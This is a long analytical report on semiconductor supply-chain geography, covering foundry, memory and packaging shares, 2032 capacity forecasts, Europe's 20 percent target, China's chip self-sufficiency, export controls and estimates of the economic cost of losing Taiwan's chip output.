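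Adding the other three Taiwanese firms in TrendForce's top ten brings the total to about 78 percent, close to the figure that *Taiwan at the Core* gives for the island's share of the foundry market. Both figures assign production to the country where a company is headquartered, so they include wafers that TSMC makes in Arizona, Japan and China. They leave out chips that Intel and the memory companies make for themselves. Zeng's forecast of TSMC's share in 2026 is only 44 percent because IDC defines the market more broadly, including packaging and manufacturing by integrated firms outside memory.

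### Memory and HBM

Memory production is spread over more countries than memory sales. The table shows SIA and BCG's capacity shares for 2022, in percent.

| | DRAM | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 52 | 30 |
| Taiwan | 20 | 4 |
| China | 18 | 26 |
| Japan | 7 | 30 |
| United States | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 7 |

American firms had a quarter of memory sales that year, but Micron makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan and most of its NAND in Singapore. Korean firms also produce abroad. Samsung has a large NAND fab in Xi'an and SK Hynix a large DRAM fab in Wuxi, so China's shares include a lot of capacity that Chinese companies do not control. The Japanese firm Kioxia shares its NAND fabs in Japan with an American partner.

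Varadarajan and colleagues expect South Korea's share to rise by 2032 to 57 percent in DRAM and 42 percent in NAND. They also expect the American share of DRAM to triple to 9 percent. That increase depends heavily on Micron, which is building fabs in Idaho and broke ground on a site in New York in January 2026.

These figures don't list high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately. HBM consists of DRAM chips stacked on a base chip, with vertical wires running through the stack. An AI processor can read far more data per second from HBM placed beside it than from ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as standard DRAM to store the same number of bits. A capacity table counts an HBM wafer like any other DRAM wafer, even though it yields less storage and sells for much more.

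Only three companies make HBM in large volumes. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix had a little under 60 percent of HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and that Samsung and Micron each had a little over 20 percent. The two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, therefore had nearly 80 percent. The ranking below SK Hynix can change quickly, because a supplier's sales depend on whether Nvidia and a few other customers approve its latest product.

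HBM is also hard to assign to a single country or segment. SK Hynix chose TSMC to make the base chips for its HBM4, while Samsung uses its own foundry. According to TrendForce, orders for these base chips helped Samsung's foundry business in the second quarter of 2026.

### Assembly, test and packaging

In 2022, China had 30 percent of the world's assembly, test and packaging (ATP) capacity. Taiwan had 27 or 28 percent, depending on which of Varadarajan and colleagues' charts one uses. Southeast Asia had about 20 percent, with the largest share in Malaysia, and the United States had 3 percent.

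These are shares of floor area, which is an even weaker guide to value than wafer counts. A hall of machines attaching wires to cheap chips counts as much as a clean room of the same size that packages AI processors. Conventional packaging accounted for $51 billion of the $95 billion market, and advanced packaging for the rest. SIA and BCG do not break down advanced packaging by country.

The most important kind of packaging for AI is TSMC's CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). TSMC places the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose very fine wiring fits more connections into a small space than an ordinary circuit board can. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month. Other firms offer similar packaging, but TSMC leads, and most of its capacity is in Taiwan.

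A fab in Arizona does not make the United States independent of Taiwan. When TSMC produced its first Arizona wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American contractor Amkor plans a packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona. It planned to spend $2 billion when Varadarajan and colleagues were writing, but by October 2025 it had raised the figure to $7 billion and scheduled production to start in early 2028. TSMC also plans two packaging plants in Arizona, SK Hynix plans one in Indiana, and Intel already packages advanced chips in New Mexico.

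Varadarajan and colleagues forecast a shift in overall packaging capacity to Southeast Asia, with Vietnam's share rising from less than 1 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2032. They put Intel's plant in Vietnam, which covers about 50,000 square metres, at under 1 percent of the world total, so the total must exceed 5 million square metres. Vietnam would therefore need at least 450,000 square metres to reach 9 percent, even if world capacity does not grow. Intel's plant and Amkor's new one of 200,000 square metres together come to little more than half of that.

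### The 2032 forecast since May 2024

Varadarajan and colleagues based their fabrication forecast on existing capacity, announced fabs and past patterns of investment. They expect companies to spend $2.3 trillion on fabs between 2024 and 2032, 28 percent of it in the United States. They forecast that American capacity will triple while world capacity roughly doubles.

On these figures, the United States would receive 28 percent of the investment but only about 19 percent of the new capacity, because advanced fabs cost much more per wafer. The rise from 10 to 14 percent therefore understates the likely gain in value. Most of that rise would come after 2025, when the forecast puts the American share at 11 percent.

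Events in the United States have mostly supported the forecast. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. The next month it said that Arizona would have about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond once it had finished all the planned fabs. Intel, however, has delayed its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031, which leaves little time for the fab to reach full output by 2032.

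The forecast has fared worse in Europe. Intel had planned a $33 billion fab complex in Magdeburg, Germany, with a $10.9 billion subsidy, and a packaging plant near Wrocław, Poland. It paused both in September 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025. TSMC and three European partners are going ahead with a fab in Dresden, but it will make chips at 12 nanometres and above. Without Magdeburg, Europe's forecast 6 percent share of leading-edge capacity depends mainly on Intel's existing site in Ireland.

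SIA and BCG's forecast looks weakest for China. It has China's share falling from 24 to 21 percent, which requires the country's capacity to grow by only 86 percent in ten years, or about 6 percent a year. In June 2024 SEMI forecast growth of 15 percent that year and 14 percent in 2025, which would be more than a third of the decade's growth in two years. SEMI expected China to have almost a third of world capacity in 2025, compared with 24 percent in SIA and BCG's forecast. SEMI may count different fabs from SIA and BCG, but Varadarajan and colleagues warn that they may have missed some Chinese sites. China's share in 2032 will probably be above 21 percent unless Chinese construction slows sharply or other countries build much faster.

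### Europe's 20 percent target

The European Union wants to produce 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030, but sources describe the target differently. Varadarajan and colleagues describe it as a doubling of Europe's share of fabrication capacity, while the EU's 2022 decision on its digital targets refers to the value of world production of "cutting-edge" semiconductors. A new fab for older car chips would help as much as any other if the target measures capacity, but less if it measures value, and it might not count at all if "cutting-edge" means the newest processes.

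Europe is likely to miss the target on any of these readings. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that its capacity share would stay at 8 percent through 2032, even with Intel's German fabs included. The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to meet the target. It cited a European Commission forecast that Europe's share of the global chip value chain would rise only from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030. The auditors estimated that Europe would need to roughly quadruple its production capacity by 2030 to meet it, because the world market is also growing.

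The auditors also questioned whether the Commission had the means to pursue the target. The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, relies mainly on national governments and companies for money. The Commission controls about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion in funding expected up to 2030. The world's leading chipmakers budgeted €405 billion for investment between 2020 and 2023.

In September 2025 all 27 member states called for a revised Chips Act, and the Commission included one in its 2026 work programme. A revised law could replace the 20 percent figure with goals for technologies in which European firms are already strong, such as lithography machines and car chips. It could do little to change the 2030 result, since a large fab usually takes several years to build and bring to full production.

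## Self-sufficiency, chokepoints and the cost of losing Taiwan's chips

Unlike Europe's 20 percent target, which is a share of world production, China's best-known target is a share of its own demand. Analysts usually read Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, as aiming for China to supply 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025. Such a target concerns dependence, meaning how badly a country would fare if others stopped selling to it.

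### China's self-sufficiency

A self-sufficiency rate is domestic chip output divided by domestic chip demand, and it depends heavily on how one defines demand. Chinese firms made about 5 percent of world chip sales in 2019, according to Khan and colleagues. Varas and colleagues put China's share of demand that year at 35 percent if chips are counted where factories assemble them into devices, and at 24 percent if they are counted where people buy the devices. Chinese firms therefore covered either 14 percent (5/35) or 21 percent (5/24) of demand. The lower rate better indicates how a chip embargo would affect Chinese factories, because its demand figure includes chips that are later exported inside phones and laptops.

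The self-sufficiency rate depends just as much on how output is measured. Wafer capacity greatly overstates it, because most of China's capacity makes cheap chips and foreign companies own much of it. China had 24 percent of the world's capacity in 2022. Dividing that by the same two demand shares gives 69 or 100 percent, which would mean China had met or nearly met its target three years early. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), a policy brief that accompanied the CSET study, put the foreign-owned share of China's capacity at more than 40 percent. The research firm IC Insights estimated that all fabs in China met 15.9 percent of Chinese demand by value in 2020, and Chinese-owned fabs only 5.9 percent.

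Unit counts also overstate China's position because they ignore price. Chinese factories made 484 billion integrated circuits in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*), and another 280 billion in the first half of 2026 (郑, 2026, *China's integrated circuit output rises 23.1% in first half*). CFi.CN's *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (2026) puts China's share of the world market in 2025 at 27.4 percent, with industry sales of 1.73 trillion yuan. The news item doesn't explain how it calculated these figures, but Chinese industry statistics usually add up the sales of designers, fabs and packagers, which double-counts inputs.

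China almost certainly missed the 70 percent target. To meet it in 2025, Chinese firms would have needed about 17 percent of world chip sales if China accounted for 24 percent of world demand, or about 25 percent if it accounted for 35 percent. American firms had 53 percent of sales that year and the two large Korean memory makers had 17 percent. The remaining 30 percent was split among all other firms, including those from China, Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

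The rate has probably risen a good deal in 2026, though partly because of higher DRAM prices, which have little to do with independence. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had revenue of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, about seven times its revenue a year earlier (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). That equals 3.4 percent of world chip sales in the quarter. CXMT's chief executive credited new capacity and better yields, but also higher DRAM prices, which raise the value of Chinese output even if the number of chips stays the same.

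A Chinese-owned fab can still depend on foreign machines, so the third measure is the share of Chinese-made tools in Chinese fabs. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that this share rose from about 25 percent in 2024 to about 35 percent in 2025. These figures probably cover only the tools installed in each year, because the share of all tools in use could rise that fast only if Chinese fabs added at least 15 percent to their stock of machines in a year and bought every new machine at home. A rough estimate for 2022 is 15 percent, since Chinese toolmakers had about 3 percent of world equipment sales and Chinese buyers made 20 percent of purchases.

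Tools vary widely around this average. Hsiao (2026) finds in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026, mostly on older processes and for Chinese customers. China still lagged in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and leading-edge production.

### Advanced chips without EUV

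Chinese fabs have never received an EUV machine, so they print their finest patterns with older immersion machines. A single exposure on these machines can't print lines as close together as a modern processor needs, so the fab splits each such layer's pattern across two or more masks and exposes and etches the wafer for each mask. Every extra pass takes machine time and must align with the previous one to within a few nanometres, which raises costs and causes more chips to fail.

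Khan was roughly right to expect that the lack of EUV would hold China at the 7-nanometre generation. SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in a Huawei phone launched in 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a newer Huawei phone used a chip made with a denser SMIC process, though that process was still much less dense than the 5-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung had been running since 2020.

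Khan also expected China to need at least a decade to develop a commercial EUV machine, if it ever succeeded. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, and that people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for working chips. China may not need an EUV machine to make advanced chips in volume. Yu (2026) argues in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* that advanced chips and lithography are separable problems, and a state willing to pay for low yields can indeed make many advanced chips with its existing machines. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, reports a forecast that China's self-sufficiency in advanced processes will reach 66 percent by 2035, which would still be below the 2025 target for all chips.

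### Chokepoints

Khan and colleagues use "chokepoint" for an item that advanced chipmaking needs and that only the United States and its allies produce. They identified chokepoints by rating China's abilities in each segment of the supply chain and picking out the weakest, so the list should shrink as China improves. CSET considers a chokepoint robust if the item is hard to copy, expensive, dependent on skills that engineers learn on the job, and sold by few suppliers. EUV machines meet all four criteria, whereas design software is hard to write but easy to pirate once a customer has a copy.

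Varas and colleagues instead count the points in the supply chain where a single region has over 65 percent of the market. They find more than 50, and treat each as a risk to everyone, whether the cause is a war, an earthquake or an embargo. The two lists only partly overlap. Japan's 56 percent share of the wafer market is below the 65 percent threshold, but Khan lists 300 mm wafers as a chokepoint because the other large suppliers are in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a concentration risk but not a chokepoint in CSET's sense, because China is the dominant supplier.

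### The argument for export controls

Khan's brief recommends that the United States and its allies deny China the inputs for advanced fabs, so that China keeps importing advanced chips and these countries can decide who in China may buy them. The argument has three premises.

The first claim is that the United States and its allies contribute 92 percent of the value of the supply chain. People quote this figure most, but it matters least to the argument. Counting fabrication and packaging by location lowers it to about 84 percent without weakening the argument. A group of countries could add 92 percent of the value and still have no leverage if buyers could replace everything those countries sold.

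The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that some inputs have no substitute. EDA software is the best test because it accounts for only 1.5 percent of value. Before designers can use a new process, the fab has to give the software companies a detailed model of it, called a process design kit. Without software that supports its process, a fab has no advanced designs to print. World chip sales of $444.5 billion therefore depended on software sales of $6.8 billion. Khan nonetheless recommends controls on software for chip designers only as a fallback, because designers could pirate it and American firms would lose the revenue.

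The third premise is that the allies will act together. Khan's appendix lists about 25 chokepoints and the smallest group of countries that could close each one. By that list, a single country can close only six: the Netherlands for EUV machines, Japan for the tracks that coat and develop wafers, and the United States for EDA software and three kinds of processor design. The others would take at least two countries. Khan advises countries to apply a control jointly or not at all, because a customer refused by one supplier will otherwise go to another.

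The second premise also applies to China. CSET's table of value has no row for gallium or the rare earths, a group of metals that fabs use for polishing and other purposes. In 2021, Khan considered the gallium risk moderate because most chips use silicon, the United States bought only half its gallium from China, and other countries could produce far more. He was more worried about rare earths because China refined almost all of the world's supply. He also noted that China's share of primary production had fallen from 97 percent to 71 percent in the eight years after it briefly cut exports in 2010.

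China has since restricted exports of both. It began licensing gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. The rare earth licences it introduced in April 2025 interrupted car production in several countries. That May the United States stopped sales of EDA software to China, and in July it lifted the restriction as part of a deal to resume rare earth exports. Each side had cut off an input that adds almost nothing to the value tables but that the other could not do without for even a few months. China's advantage is less durable, because other countries can open mines and refineries in a few years if they pay for them, while no company outside the Netherlands has yet sold an EUV machine.

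### How the rules developed

A control on tools needs a threshold, because the same kinds of machine also make harmless older chips. Khan's brief compares four thresholds. Under each, China would lose the tools for processes at or below the threshold. The cost column shows how much more it would cost to use the best chips China could still make than to use 5-nanometre chips.

| Threshold | Chinese tool purchases affected, 2021 forecast | Cost relative to 5 nm |
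|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | $9.6 billion | 25 times |
| 28 nm | $7.5 billion | 13 times |
| 16 nm | $1.1 billion | 5 times |
| 5 nm | 0 | Less than 2 times |

The American export rules of October 2022 set the threshold for logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres, where toolmakers had little to lose and China had made little progress. They also stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips. The United States then needed its allies to restrict equipment too. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, but Khan listed immersion machines as uncontrolled. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands restricted the more advanced immersion machines that September.

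In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls on China. American companies make only about a fifth of it, but the rule also covers chips made abroad with American tools or software, so it applies to Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States had used the same method against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC complied.

The AI chip rules have been the least stable. Khan had advised allowing sales of advanced chips to civilian buyers in China and refusing them only to the military, supercomputing centres and human rights abusers. The 2022 rules were much broader, but they have since loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review such sales case by case. *China chip substitution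 accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu 2026) reports that by July Beijing was also resisting, pressing the country's AI companies to use more domestic chips.

### Whether controls backfire

Toolmakers and chip companies object that export controls reduce the revenue that pays for their research and give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese rivals. In Khan's figures, China accounted for 29 percent of Applied Materials' revenue, 18 percent of Tokyo Electron's and 15 percent of ASML's. Both founding studies come from organizations involved in this dispute, since SIA lobbies for the industry and CSET published Khan's brief.

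Khan replies that toolmakers would lose very little in the long term. Global demand for chips doesn't depend on where the fabs are, so a fab that China can't build will be built in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States and need the same machines. In the meantime, governments could cover the losses by spending as much on research as the firms lose in gross margin.

Sales so far fit the reply. Chipmakers bought about $135 billion of equipment in 2025, compared with $77 billion in 2019. Khan's own fear that broad controls on chips could do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry hasn't come true either. American firms had their highest share of world chip sales since 1984. But neither figure shows what would have happened without controls, because AI spending explains much of both results and China bought tools heavily in these years, including many that the rules still allowed.

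The rise of Chinese tools from 25 to 35 percent of installations is the best evidence for the objection. Khan's reply assumes that lost Chinese orders reappear elsewhere, but orders that go to Chinese toolmakers do not. Zhang, writing in the state-run Global Times, credits American controls with speeding up self-sufficiency, though Beijing would like Washington to believe this. China was already spending about $15 billion a year on chip subsidies before the main controls, but only 8 percent of an early round went to tools and materials. The controls probably did not start the substitution, but they gave Chinese fabs a strong reason to try domestic machines they would otherwise have turned down.

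A related worry is that China, shut out of advanced chips, will flood the market for older ones. Stewart (2025), in *Sarah Stewart Testimony*, supported controls on advanced chips but told a US congressional commission that Chinese overcapacity was depressing the prices of basic ones. Hsiao's account of full fabs and rising prices a year later doesn't fit Stewart's, at least for now.

### What losing Taiwan's output would cost

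Taiwan adds about a tenth of the value in the semiconductor supply chain, but a stoppage there would cost the world far more than the value of its chips. Estimates of the loss range from half a trillion dollars to more than ten trillion, mainly because they measure different things.

The earliest of these estimates, by SIA and BCG in 2021, is that if Taiwan made no chips for a year, its chip companies would lose $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers up to $500 billion, as the Taipei Times reported. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* adds up the business that a Chinese blockade would put at risk, based on research from 2022. Staff of the US International Trade Commission modelled prices in a 2023 paper, which ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, summarises. The same year, the Institute for Economics and Peace estimated the effect of a blockade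 on world GDP, according to the Taipei Times. Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled both a blockade and a war.

| Estimate | Scenario | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA and BCG | No Taiwanese chips for a year | Company revenue | $42 billion for chipmakers, up to $500 billion for electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade, at an annual rate | Revenue and trade at risk | Over $2 trillion |
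| US trade commission staff | Major disruption of US chip trade with Taiwan | US prices and output | Logic chip prices up 59%, US output up 5% at most |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade, one year | World GDP | Down 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, one year | World GDP | Down 5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics | US–China war, one year | World GDP | Down 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |

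The SIA and BCG figures are now far too low. TrendForce's data imply that TSMC alone took in about $39 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as SIA and BCG expected all of Taiwan's chip companies to lose in a year.

Most of Rhodium's total is $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips. Rhodium estimated this by assuming that an industry loses revenue in proportion to the share of its chips that come from TSMC. It added $565 billion of other trade with Taiwan and $270 billion of trade with China that would lose its bank financing. Rhodium says the total isn't a loss of GDP. Revenue counts the same inputs several times, as chip sales do, and some of the business would move elsewhere. The total also leaves out sanctions. Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post that a later study by Rhodium and the Atlantic Council put the cost of full G7 sanctions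 on China at $3 trillion.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. It assumes that production falls in step with chip supply, because a car that lacks one chip can't leave the factory. In a blockade, output drops by 60 percent in advanced electronics and by 30 percent in cars, home electronics and other sectors that use older chips. These sectors produce 5.3 percent of world value added, so the direct loss is between 1.6 and 3.2 percent of world output. Knock-on losses at their suppliers, new tariffs and a fall in financial markets bring the total loss to 5.3 percent, which matches the sectors' share of value added only by coincidence.

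The war scenario also includes major disruptions unrelated to Taiwan's fabs. Trade between the United States and China stops, fighting closes ports across East Asia, and China withholds its own chips, which removes another 32 percent of the world's capacity for older types. The difference between the two scenarios is 4.3 percent of world GDP, or nearly $5 trillion. The $10.6 trillion estimate for the war scenario therefore includes losses from a war between the world's two largest economies as well as from the loss of Taiwan's chips.

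These results are very sensitive to small changes in assumptions. USIP's *Costly Conflict* cites an earlier Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war would reduce China's GDP by 16.7 percent. Bloomberg's February 2026 estimate was 11 percent. In June, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reported a Bloomberg estimate of about 7 percent for China and a little over 8 percent for the world. The model excludes an interruption in critical minerals. If every factory that uses chips had to stop, the loss in a war would exceed 15 percent of world GDP.

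The main disagreement is over how far buyers could adapt. In the trade commission's model, chips become more expensive and the users who need them most can outbid the rest. In Bloomberg's model, production stops when a chip is missing. Bloomberg's assumption looks closer to the truth for the first few months. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that a company switching to a different chip has to change its software and get the product recertified, and Bloomberg expects inventories to run out within weeks. Over a full year, the assumption is probably too pessimistic for carmakers, which get only about 18 percent of their chips from Taiwan and mostly use older types that other countries also make. It is about right for Apple, which could lose more than 90 percent of iPhone sales.

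None of these models shows who would get the remaining chips. According to Leonard, European officials once played out a scenario in which Taiwan's chip exports fell by half, and they were confident their economies would cope. The delegates representing Taipei and Washington told them that the United States would get all the chips because Taiwan depends on American military support.
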